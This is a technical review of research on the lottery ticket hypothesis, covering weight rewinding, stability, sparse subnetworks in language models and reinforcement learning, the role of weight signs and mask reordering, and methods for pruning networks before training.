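With rewinding, IMP returns the surviving weights after each round of pruning to W_k, their values after a short period of dense training, instead of to W₀. The larger networks then also produced matching subnetworks, which began to match at close to the same rewinding point at which they became stable. For ResNet-20, that point was step 500 of 63,000. In their 2019 version of the study, Frankle and colleagues also found a subnetwork with 20% of ResNet-50's weights that matched on ImageNet when rewound to epoch 6 of 90.

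Rewinding also helped the sparse networks fit their training data. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks could not fit all of it when reset to step 0, but they reached zero training error when rewound to a later step. The sparse networks therefore have enough weights to fit the data, and they fail at step 0 at least partly because SGD does not find the right values from that starting point.

Rewinding has since become a standard part of the procedure, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still recommends it for larger and deeper networks, but it is not always necessary. *Playing Lottery Tickets in Style Transfer Models* (2022) tested two networks that repaint a photograph in the style of another picture. One matched its unpruned version at up to 89.2% sparsity and the other at up to 73.7%, whether the weights went back to step 0 or to a point as late as 40% of the way through training. A variant called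 learning rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, as *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) explains. It can produce accurate sparse networks, but it doesn't test whether early weights suffice, because it never goes back to them.

### Does stability cause matching?

The best evidence that stability matters comes from changing the training recipe. With a learning rate of 0.1 from the first step, the VGG-16 subnetwork with 1.5% of the weights was unstable at step 0 and reached 90.9% accuracy. When the rate rose gradually to 0.1, the corresponding subnetwork was stable at step 0 and reached 93.2% without rewinding. The dense network scored 93.7% under the first recipe and 93.4% under the second, so a weaker baseline does not explain the improvement. But each recipe also produced its own mask, so some of the gain may come from the change in mask.

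In their 2019 study, Frankle and colleagues suggested how stability could help. They trained subnetworks alone and measured how far their weights ended up from the values the same weights reach when the dense network is trained. LeNet's winning tickets ended 1.6 times closer than random subnetworks of the same size. Frankle and colleagues hypothesized that a subnetwork whose weights end up close to those values will have nearly the same accuracy as the dense network, and that resistance to noise lets it get that close reliably. They did not test this hypothesis separately from the correlation that suggested it.

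Only very sparse networks seem to need stability to reach full accuracy. A dense ResNet-20 is unstable at step 0 and still trains well, because either of the regions it might reach is good enough. Subnetworks became stable and matching at about the same rewinding step when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained in ResNet-20, and between 6.9% and 1.5% in VGG-16. IMP also found non-trivial matching subnetworks at higher densities in both networks, but these did not become stable and matching at the same step.

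Stability is also not sufficient for a subnetwork to match the dense network's accuracy. Random LeNet subnetworks with 3.5% of the weights are nearly stable at step 0, with error rising only slightly between copies, but they reach 96.7% accuracy while the dense network reaches 98.3%. In the 2019 experiments, random subnetworks became more stable with later rewinding but remained less accurate than IMP subnetworks. ResNet-20 subnetworks below 13.4% density did not match the dense network at any rewinding step that Frankle and colleagues tried, though their error still fell when they became stable.

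Rewinding also changes more than stability. In the first 500 steps, ResNet-20 trains on every image at least once and its weights move towards a solution. Both might help a sparse network regardless of noise. An experiment to isolate stability would have to vary it while keeping the mask, the starting weights and the amount of prior training fixed. Without such an experiment, the safest interpretation is that a very sparse subnetwork fails when SGD noise can still send it to different regions of the loss landscape, and that it also needs a suitable mask. Connectivity between successive rounds of pruning is a separate measurement, and is relevant to why IMP finds good masks.

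### Tickets in language models

Rewinding also helped with translation, one of the two tasks on which Gale and colleagues had failed. *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that rewound tickets in a Transformer with 60 million weights did about as well as magnitude pruning up to 85% sparsity, and worse beyond that. Matching magnitude pruning is a weaker standard than matching the dense network. The BERT tickets that Chen and colleagues found later that year matched the full model, but they started from pretrained weights.

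Testing for a ticket at the random initialization of a modern language model would take a great deal of compute, because each round of IMP would repeat pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers have mostly studied related questions with experiments that need less compute.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether a sparse language model can start from random weights. They pretrained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed half of its weights in one step, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. Two of the six pruning methods they tested, Wanda and SparseGPT, remove individual weights. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, and SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove so that each layer's output changes as little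 as possible. For comparison, they trained the same sparse architectures from random weights, first on 50 billion tokens and then on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning.

| Pruning method | Pruned and retrained | Random weights, 50 billion tokens | Random weights, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
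| SparseGPT | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |

The 2:4 versions keep exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that some hardware can run faster. With equal retraining, networks with inherited weights score between four and seven points higher than random networks. When the random networks are trained on as much data as the whole pipeline uses, the lead shrinks to about one point for free patterns. The 2:4 results are then mixed, with Wanda's 2:4 network slightly more accurate than its random counterpart but worse at predicting text.

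A language model with half its weights removed can train from random values and perform nearly as well as a pruned model that keeps its trained weights, if it gets enough data. This does not settle whether language models contain winning tickets, because Xu and colleagues compared trained weights with new random ones and did not reset the surviving weights to their own initial or early values. They also left random masks out of the main comparison, and at 50% density a random mask might do just as well, as it does in VGG-16.

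At higher sparsities, the methods that work best let the mask change during training. AC/DC, for example, alternates between training a sparse network and training the dense one, choosing a new mask after each dense phase. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) examined what the dense phases contribute in a ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed. Many weights outside the mask received large gradients when they returned, and some grew enough to enter the next mask. This gives training a chance to correct a bad choice of mask, which it doesn't have when the mask is fixed.

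Nittala and colleagues then replaced the later dense phases with sparse ones, which train only the active weights and a small number of inactive weights with high gradients. This method needs less computation and matched AC/DC on image tasks. In experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they also reported better text prediction and better average scores on tasks the model had not trained for. However, the method begins with dense training. The results show that most of the weights can stay switched off for most of training, which is a weaker claim than saying that one fixed subnetwork would have been enough from the start.

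### Reinforcement learning and small subnetworks

After pretraining, many language models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), instead train the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven algorithms and ten models, 68.5–96% of the weights did not change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The weights that did change were spread fairly evenly over almost all layers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights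 unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues then ran a version of the lottery ticket experiment. They trained a model in full, marked the weights that had changed, returned to the starting model and trained only the marked weights on the same data. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% on a set of reasoning and science tests, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained one. With an algorithm called PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, and the fully trained one scored 69.8%.

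They also found that the two models' weights were nearly identical, and argued that this goes beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns only accuracy. With PRIME, 90.5% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all of them to within 0.0001. But most of this agreement is automatic, because neither run changed the weights outside the subnetwork. Agreement to within 0.0001 also means little if training moves most weights by less than that. The overlap between separate runs is more informative. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

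Rounding explains part of the sparsity. These models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients in reinforcement learning are dense, but that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.1 would need a change of about 0.0004 to register, while a typical learning rate is around 0.000003. The same paper cites a finding that the sparsity vanishes when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is more robust. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounts the unchanged weights in a way that allows for BF16's uneven precision, and finds 36–92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. It seems that reinforcement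 learning changes most weights very slightly, and that rounding removes the smallest changes.

### A subnetwork of updates is not a subnetwork of weights

Both experiments use a mask, but the masks do different things. A lottery ticket is the network

f(x; m ⊙ θ)

in which every weight outside the mask is zero. After restricted reinforcement learning, the network is

f(x; θ_pre + m ⊙ Δ)

where θ_pre is the list of pretrained weights and Δ is the change that training makes to them. The weights outside this mask keep their pretrained values and go on contributing to every output. If the mask covers 1% of a model with 490 million weights, training adjusts 4.9 million of them, but the finished model still uses all 490 million. It is no smaller or faster than before.

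A winning ticket at 1% density would mean that 1% of the network can learn the task on its own, while an update mask at 1% density means that a model that already has most of the ability it needs can adapt by changing 1% of its weights.

### Random subnetworks suffice for reinforcement learning

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether it matters which weights are trained. They used three open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, two with 0.5 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion. They picked 1% of the weights at random, froze the rest, and trained the models for 100 to 150 steps on school mathematics or on sorting names alphabetically. They tried 20 random masks, and nearly all matched or beat full training in the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

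The experiments used five masks at each of the smaller densities. Performance stayed close to full training down to 0.05% of the weights, about 247,000 in the smaller models. It dropped sharply at 0.01% and collapsed at 0.001%. The sparse runs needed much higher learning rates, 0.0001 at 1% density compared with 0.000001 for full training, and they broke down more often. Choosing weights only from the first or last layer worked worse than choosing them at random from the whole model.

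Nearly all of the masks succeed despite being so different, which is more informative than the small overlap that Adewuyi and colleagues emphasize. Two masks share about 0.5% of the weights that either contains, but two random 1% masks would overlap just as little.

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the result to the small size of each update. Reinforcement learning keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was a step earlier, so, they argue, only a few directions of change matter, and a random set of weights can reproduce almost any movement in those directions. As evidence, they collected 150 gradients from one training run and found that about 44 directions accounted for most of their variation. However, 150 gradients cannot span more than 150 directions in any model. Also, if only 44 directions mattered, a few hundred random weights should be enough, yet performance collapsed with about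 4,000. They also cite earlier work in which random masks at 0.001% density sufficed for supervised fine-tuning on language tasks, which suggests that the explanation may have more to do with pretraining than with reinforcement learning.

For this kind of training, the result counts against the idea of one privileged ticket. Mukherjee and colleagues had shown that training only the weights that change in full training is enough. If training a random 1% is also enough, their result doesn't show that those weights are special. The overlap in those weights across seeds still needs an explanation, but it may reflect which weights are easiest to move rather than which ones the task requires. The comparison is indirect because the two groups used different models and algorithms. Testing a random mask in Mukherjee and colleagues' own setting would be better.

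The success of random masks is less of a problem for the original effect, because Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis never required a unique ticket. It requires a range of densities at which IMP masks match the full network's accuracy and random masks fail to. VGG-16 has such a range when all weights outside the mask are zero. In reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, random update masks work at densities of 1% and even 0.05%, so those densities are trivial by the same standard.

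## What does a winning ticket preserve?

A winning ticket consists of a mask and starting weights, each with a sign and a size. The mask alone is not enough, because the ticket loses its advantage when its starting weights are replaced with new random ones. That test changes the signs and sizes together, so later experiments changed them separately. In small networks, keeping the mask and the original signs preserves nearly all of the benefit. In larger networks, the useful signs are the ones the weights acquire during training. There is also good evidence that a ticket ends training very close to the pruned network that supplied its mask.

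### Zeros, signs and sizes

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) varied the procedure's rule for choosing which weights to keep, the values of the kept weights and the values of the removed ones. They used the same four small networks as Frankle and Carbin, LeNet-300-100 on MNIST and Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 on CIFAR-10.

Keeping the weights whose absolute value had grown the most worked as well as keeping the largest ones, and slightly better in Conv-2 and Conv-4. Keeping the smallest weights was worse than choosing at random.

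Zhou and colleagues replaced the initial values of the kept weights in three ways: with new random draws, with the original values shuffled within each layer, and with a constant size for each layer and random signs. All three versions trained worse than the original ticket. All three improved when each new value had the same sign as the one it replaced, and the shuffled and constant versions then did about as well as the original. Because a ticket can do this well even when all the kept weights in a layer start at the same size, lucky starting sizes don't explain the ticket's success in these networks. Zhou and colleagues concluded that training works from almost anywhere with the right signs, but has trouble moving a weight through zero.

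Pruning also sets each removed weight to zero and freezes it there. When Zhou and colleagues froze the removed weights at their initial values instead, the networks did worse, except in some cases at high sparsity. They suspected that magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that were already shrinking. If a weight falls from 0.05 to 0.01 in training, setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. The resulting networks matched ordinary tickets at low sparsity and beat them at high sparsity. The reverse rule, which zeroed the weights that had grown, did worse than zeroing the same number at random.

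So the mask contains some information about which direction training moved the weights. But the modified networks are not smaller, because many of the "removed" weights remain at nonzero values.

### Accuracy without training

If a mask moves weights towards their trained values, it should improve a network before any further training. An untrained LeNet recognizes about 10% of MNIST digits, which is chance. Applying a magnitude mask from a trained copy raises this to nearly 40%, with the remaining weights still at their random values. Zhou and colleagues called a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask.

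The best simple rule in "Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" kept weights that were large after training and had not changed sign. It gave 79% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. The better-known figures of 86% and 41% come from the same kind of mask, but with each kept weight replaced by a constant of the same sign. So they measure the combined effect of the mask and the initial signs, without the random initial sizes.

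Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask itself. They left the weights at their random values and used SGD to adjust a score for each one, which set the probability of keeping it. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. When the weights were given a constant magnitude and each layer was scaled up to make up for its missing weights, accuracy rose to 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training. But this search adjusts as many numbers as ordinary training does, and some of the masks removed as little as 7% of the weights. The experiment shows that choosing weights can substitute for adjusting them, but not that an ordinary ticket starts out nearly trained.

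Higher initial accuracy doesn't guarantee a better ticket. Masks that kept weights with unchanged signs gave the highest accuracy before training, but slightly lower accuracy than ordinary magnitude masks after it. Zhou and colleagues note that this comparison may be flawed, because when too few weights had kept their signs, the rule filled the remaining places at random.

### Which signs matter in larger networks?

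The result about initial signs did not extend to deeper networks. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos reported in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) that giving the weights new random magnitudes harmed these networks, even when the signs were preserved. Shuffling the weights within their signs after the early phase of training also did great damage.

Later work had more success with signs from further into training. *Sign-In to the Lottery* tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 10% of its weights. The masks came from three methods: AC/DC, which alternates sparse and dense training; RigL, which regularly replaces small weights with inactive ones that have large gradients; and STR, which gradually shrinks small weights to zero. The paper then kept each mask fixed and trained the network from different starting weights.

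| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RigL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sizes, final signs | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Random sizes, signs from epoch 10 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Random sizes, random signs | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Original method, for comparison | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |

The final signs restore each method's full accuracy, while the final sizes recover almost none of the accuracy lost with random weights. The masks also help little without the signs, since a random mask with random weights reached 71.6% on the same task, better than the AC/DC and STR masks with random weights. Signs from epoch 10 of 100 were nearly sufficient for AC/DC and RigL but left STR two points short of full accuracy.

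About half of the weights changed sign between initialization and the end of training, so the final signs matched the initial ones about as often as random signs would. A sparse network that starts from the final signs receives one bit of information from training for every weight it keeps, so its success does not show that a winning ticket existed at initialization.

*Find A Winning Sign* tried to carry trained signs over to any random initialization. It took a mask and its signs from learning rate rewinding, the variant of IMP that keeps the trained weights between rounds, and drew new random sizes for the weights. With about 9% of the weights on CIFAR-100, the new network no longer lay in the same low-error region as the old one. The cause was the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Their scaling parameters start at one and almost always stay positive, so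 their sizes reflect what the network learned but their signs do not. When the network kept its trained normalization parameters, it trained to a solution with no high error barrier on the straight line to the original one.

The paper's method, AWS, removes this dependence. During training, each pass through the network uses normalization parameters picked at random between their initial and current values, so the network learns to tolerate having them reset later. With a signed mask from AWS, randomly initialized networks came close to the dense network's accuracy on several architectures and datasets. The paper attributes the earlier failure in deeper networks to resetting the normalization parameters.

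### Why a sparse network has trouble changing its signs

In principle, SGD can correct a bad sign by moving the weight through zero. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, showed how this can fail in a network with a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = a · max(wx, 0)

The network has to learn the function max(x, 0), so it needs a positive w and a product aw of 1. The two weights start with equal absolute values, and training in very small steps keeps them equal. There are four possible combinations of signs:

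- If a and w are both positive, training succeeds.
- If w is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, where the right answer is zero. Training shrinks its output until the neuron falls silent. This happens whether a is positive or negative.
- If w is positive and a is negative, the neuron responds to the right inputs with the wrong sign. Training raises a and lowers w, and both approach zero together, where the gradient vanishes.

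With random signs, the sparse network therefore fails three times out of four. Extra inputs can help by keeping the neuron active while the weight on the relevant input changes from negative to positive, provided that a is positive. After pruning removes the irrelevant inputs, IMP returns the relevant weight to its negative starting value and fails again. Learning rate rewinding keeps the corrected sign, which lowers the probability of failure from 3/4 to 1/2.

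Gadhikar and Burkholz looked for the same mechanism in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They compared learning rate rewinding with IMP that rewound the weights to an early training step. Under learning rate rewinding, most sign changes happened in the first rounds, when the network still had many weights, and the signs then settled. Under IMP, the signs kept flipping from round to round. When they gave IMP the mask and signs from learning rate rewinding, it matched the accuracy of learning rate rewinding, even though it still reset the weight magnitudes to early values in every round. Much of the accuracy lost by rewinding the weights therefore seems to come from losing the learned signs.

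They also flipped 30% of the signs at random after removing 20% of the weights. Both methods recovered fully on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. This experiment gives more direct evidence than the counts of sign changes because it alters the signs and measures the effect.

*Sign-In to the Lottery* tried to make sign changes easier without dense training. It replaces each weight θ with a product of two trainable numbers, u and v, so that the weight moves at a speed proportional to √(θ² + β), where β = u² − v², and keeps moving as it nears zero. In the one-neuron network, this lets the weight a change sign when it moves faster than w. It does not make a negative w positive, and the paper proves that no continuous rewriting of the weights can, because the gradient vanishes when w reaches zero. On ImageNet, the method raised the accuracy of a random 10% mask from 71.6% to 72.2%, still 2.5 points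 below AC/DC.

### Tickets relearn the pruned solution

A winning ticket might also succeed because it is easier to train. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) tested this by measuring the squared length of the gradient, which estimates how much the loss will fall in one step. Winning tickets have small gradients at the start, as do sparse networks with ordinary random weights, so larger initial gradients can't explain the tickets' success.

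Evci and colleagues then compared trained tickets with the pruned network that supplied their mask. They tested LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with 5% of its weights remaining, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 20% remaining. They trained each masked network five times starting from the ticket's weights and five times starting from new random weights.

The LeNet-5 ticket started at a distance of 13.6 from the pruned network's weights, compared with 17.5 for a random start, and after training it was more than three times closer than the random start. The ResNet-50 tickets finished at a distance of 39, compared with 216 for random starts. Error did not rise along the straight line between the weights of a trained ticket and those of the pruned network, but it clearly rose between the pruned network and one trained from random weights.

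The tickets also made similar predictions to the pruned network. On ImageNet, their predictions differed from its predictions on 9.4% of images, compared with 20.3% for networks trained from random weights. Part of this gap arose because the networks trained from random weights were less accurate than the tickets (71.2% compared with 75.7%). But ResNet-50s that were trained and pruned separately, and were as accurate as the tickets, still differed from the original pruned network on 16.2% of images, so a ticket resembles that network more closely than its accuracy alone would explain.

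This similarity makes tickets less useful to combine, because averaging the predictions of several networks helps when they make different mistakes. Combining five tickets added only 0.5 points to their average accuracy on ImageNet, while combining five separately pruned networks added 2.1.

A ticket seems to lead back to one solution that training had already found. These results count against the idea that it is a generally good starting point from which training can reach many good solutions. Evci and colleagues argue that some changes to a ticket are harmless because training can still reach the same solution from the altered weights. For ResNet-50, the rewound weights had already been through about six epochs of dense training, which must account for some of the closeness. The LeNet-5 tickets started from step 0, so for them the initial weights and the mask were enough. How the rounds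 of pruning keep that solution within reach is a separate question.

### Reordering the neurons

If a ticket leads back to one solution, its mask may fail on new initial weights because they lead to a different solution. Adnan and colleagues traced part of this failure to the order of the neurons. The order doesn't affect what a network computes, so two networks can have the same features in different places. Suppose the third neuron in one network detects horizontal edges and the seventh does so in another. A mask made for the first network keeps the edge detector's connections at the third neuron, but the second network's edge detector is the seventh.

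Adnan and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train dense networks A and B from different random weights, and use IMP to find a mask for A.
2. Match the neurons of A to those of B, layer by layer, by how similar their outputs are on the training data.
3. Reorder A's mask according to this matching.
4. Take B's weights from an early point in training, apply the reordered mask and train the sparse network.

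In the results below, the sparse networks start from weights at epoch 50 of 200, or epoch 25 of 80 on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that reordering the mask recovers.

| Network and dataset | Density | A's weights, A's mask | B's weights, A's mask | B's weights, reordered mask | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 65.1% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 40% |
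| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 3% | 56.9% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 45% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 82.0% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 65% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 3% | 81.1% | 76.9% | 79.6% | 64% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 91.0% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.8% | 27% |

Reordering leaves the number of weights in each layer unchanged, so the improvement must come from which neurons the weights connect. This rules out the explanation that a good mask only sets the right density for each layer. It also shows that initial values other than A's can suit A's mask.

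Finding the best matching is computationally hard, and the method only approximates it. The approximation is better in wide networks, which may be why the wide ResNet-20 recovers more. Adnan and colleagues blame poor matching for the large remaining loss on ImageNet, but without a better matching nobody can tell how much of that loss has another cause.

B's weights had also already been through at least a quarter of dense training. When training started from step 0 instead, reordering barely helped. In the ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, with 10% of the weights kept, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 59.3%. A's own ticket reached only 59.8% from step 0, so there was little benefit to transfer.

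The networks with reordered masks learned solutions that differed from A's. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the weights, they disagreed with each other on 10.7% of images, compared with 3.5% for repeated runs of the original ticket. Individually they were less accurate, at 89.4% compared with 91.2%, but five of them combined reached 91.8%, slightly more than the 91.4% of five combined tickets. The solution therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the mask.

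This may also explain why signs are so useful. The signs of a neuron's incoming weights largely determine what it responds to, so a mask with trained signs can give each neuron its role even when the sizes of the weights are random. A mask without signs needs weights whose neurons already have matching roles or will soon take them on. No experiment here tests this link directly, but it would explain both sets of results.

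### Features in a toy model

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) built a small network in which, unlike in most networks, researchers can directly read what each neuron will come to detect. The network learns to evaluate a logical formula that is true if all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on.

The network first mixes the inputs with a matrix C₀ and then passes the result to a hidden layer with weights W₁. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ describes how each hidden neuron responds to each original input. After training, a neuron that contributes evidence for "true" tends to have four positive values in C₁ for a group, and one that contributes evidence against it tends to have one positive and three negative. Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore count, for any neuron and group, how many of the four signs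 had to change to complete one of these patterns. They called a location (a neuron paired with a group) "near" if at most one sign was wrong.

They trained a dense network with 32 hidden neurons, used a score based on second derivatives to choose half of the hidden layer's weights to keep, and reset those weights to their initial values. The ticket reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the dense network and 73.6% for a random mask of the same density. Before retraining, 37% of locations were near in both the ticket and the random mask, but they were not the same locations. In the ticket, 69% of the locations that went on to hold a complete pattern had started near, compared with 55% with the random mask. When they reset the weights to their values at epoch 10 instead, the figure for tickets was 79%.

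Even the random mask's 55% is well above 37%, because training tends to finish patterns that are nearly complete. The ticket's advantage over the random mask is a further 14 points. In this model, a ticket preserves unfinished features in places where training can complete them. A pattern for the same group often turned up in a different neuron than in the dense network, which agrees with Adnan and colleagues' finding that a neuron's position matters less than its role.

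Removing a weight from W₁ changes a neuron's response to many inputs at once, because C₀ has mixed them. A mask can therefore bring a pattern closer to completion before training, which suggests one way a supermask might work. But the evidence comes from a very small task at 50% density, where the random mask was only about three points worse. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to curing cancer in mice and do not claim that the same patterns exist in larger networks.

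### Transfer between datasets

As Evci and colleagues recount, Morcos and colleagues found in 2019 that tickets from large image datasets also work on smaller ones, but not the other way around. A ticket from a large dataset must therefore preserve something more general than the details of its own training images, even if it leads back to an old solution.

Evci and colleagues suggest that this is ordinary transfer learning. Networks trained on large datasets learn features that are useful for smaller datasets, and a ticket that relearns such a network would recover those features. Similarly, among the BERT masks described earlier, the one from BERT's original training task transferred much better than most of the others.

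This explanation fits the asymmetry, but Evci and colleagues did not test it on transferred tickets. A direct test would take a ticket found on a large dataset, train it on a small one, and measure whether its weights and predictions end up closer to those of the original pruned network than do those of an equally accurate network trained only on the small dataset.

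## Can a winning ticket be found without training the full network?

IMP has to train the full network before choosing a mask. If choosing a mask took less computation, sparse training could reduce the total. The question also matters for theory, because a mask that researchers can find from the random initial weights alone needs a different explanation from one that depends on what the network learns during training. Several groups have tried to choose masks before training, but at high sparsity their networks are less accurate than networks pruned after training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) still describes finding tickets before training as impractical.

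### Scoring untrained weights

Pruning at initialization usually works by giving every weight a score and removing the weights that score worst. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, scored a weight by how strongly it affects the loss. They attached a switch to each weight, set to 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is absent. Turning off the switches one at a time would take a separate pass through the network for every weight. Instead, they took the derivative of the loss with respect to each switch, which a single forward and backward pass gives for all of them. This derivative is the weight times its gradient, so the score is

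s_j = |w_j · ∂L/∂w_j|

SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.05, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, which scores 0.01. SNIP needs only one batch of data to compute the scores, 100 images for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.

Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that an untrained network's loss is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. Their method, GraSP, tries to preserve the speed of learning, as measured by the squared length of the gradient g. Removing weight j changes that quantity by about −2w_j(Hg)_j, where H is the Hessian, so GraSP uses the score

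s_j = −w_j (Hg)_j

A positive score means that removing the weight should make the gradient larger, so GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores. The premise that a larger initial gradient helps a pruned network train is doubtful, since Evci and colleagues found that winning tickets start with small gradients.

SynFlow, from Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, uses no data at all. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones and adds up the outputs to get a number R. The score is

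s_j = |w_j| · ∂R/∂|w_j|

In a simple network, this equals a sum over all paths from input to output through weight j. Each path contributes the product of the absolute values of its weights, so a path with weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.01.

SynFlow removes weights over 100 rounds and recomputes the scores each time. This avoids layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in a layer and disconnects the network. Tanaka and colleagues proved that scores of this kind add up to the same total in every layer of a simple network. A layer with 100,000 weights therefore has an average score 100 times lower than a layer with 1,000, and pruning in one step can remove all of its weights. Recomputing the scores each round helps because the large layer's average score rises as the layer shrinks.

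### Accuracy compared with pruning after training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared the three methods with magnitude pruning, applied either before or after training. To keep the comparison fair, they pruned the trained networks in one shot rather than over many rounds. The table gives the largest share of weights each method could remove without lowering accuracy.

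| Network and dataset | Random mask | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

The gap between pruning at initialization and pruning after training is larger than it looks from the percentages. In ResNet-18, SNIP has to keep 10.7% of the weights, three times as many as magnitude pruning after training. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, no method for pruning at initialization reached full accuracy at any sparsity where random masks failed. Pruning after training reached full accuracy at up to 73.8% sparsity in ResNet-20 and 67.2% in ResNet-50.

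Even the gains on VGG-16 are uncertain. In the same group's study of linear mode connectivity, random masks matched the dense VGG-16 with 83% of the weights removed, well beyond the 59% that SNIP and SynFlow reached here. The limit of trivial sparsity clearly depends on the set-up and on what counts as a match.

None of the methods was best everywhere. Removing the smallest randomly initialized weights before training, which uses neither data nor gradients, gave the best results on ResNet-20 at the sparsities where pruning after training still matches the dense network.

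### Shuffling the mask

Frankle and colleagues then tested whether accuracy depended on which weights the masks kept and on those weights' initial values. In one test, they randomly shuffled each layer's mask, which keeps the same number of weights in the layer but changes which ones remain. In another, they kept the mask and drew new initial weights. Neither change reduced accuracy for any method that prunes at initialization, and shuffling sometimes improved it. Both changes reduced accuracy when the mask came from magnitude pruning after training.

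If shuffling a mask within each layer doesn't reduce accuracy, the only useful information in the mask is how many weights to keep in each layer. This undermines the inventors' explanations of why their methods work. Lee and colleagues wanted to identify important connections, but other connections in the same layers work just as well. GraSP did equally well when Frankle and colleagues reversed its ranking and kept the weights it would have removed.

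Magnitude pruning before training can beat random pruning solely because of the share of weights it keeps in each layer. Standard random initialization gives wide layers smaller weights, so a single cut-off removes a larger share of the weights in those layers. When Frankle and colleagues initialized all layers with the same spread of values, the method did no better than random pruning.

Shuffling helped SynFlow at very high sparsity because SynFlow tends to remove whole neurons. Once a neuron loses an outgoing weight, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so their scores fall and SynFlow is more likely to remove them in the next round. At the highest sparsity where pruning after training still matched the full network's accuracy, SynFlow had removed 52% of the neurons (here, convolutional filters) in VGG-16, compared with 11% for SNIP. After shuffling, almost all the neurons remained.

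When Frankle and colleagues trained the dense network before pruning it, magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow all improved, and their masks became sensitive to shuffling. Random pruning did not improve, so the extra training alone didn't explain the gain. But the improvement was slow. In ResNet-20, magnitude pruning needed 25,000 steps of dense training to match the accuracy of a ticket pruned at the end of training and rewound to step 1,000.

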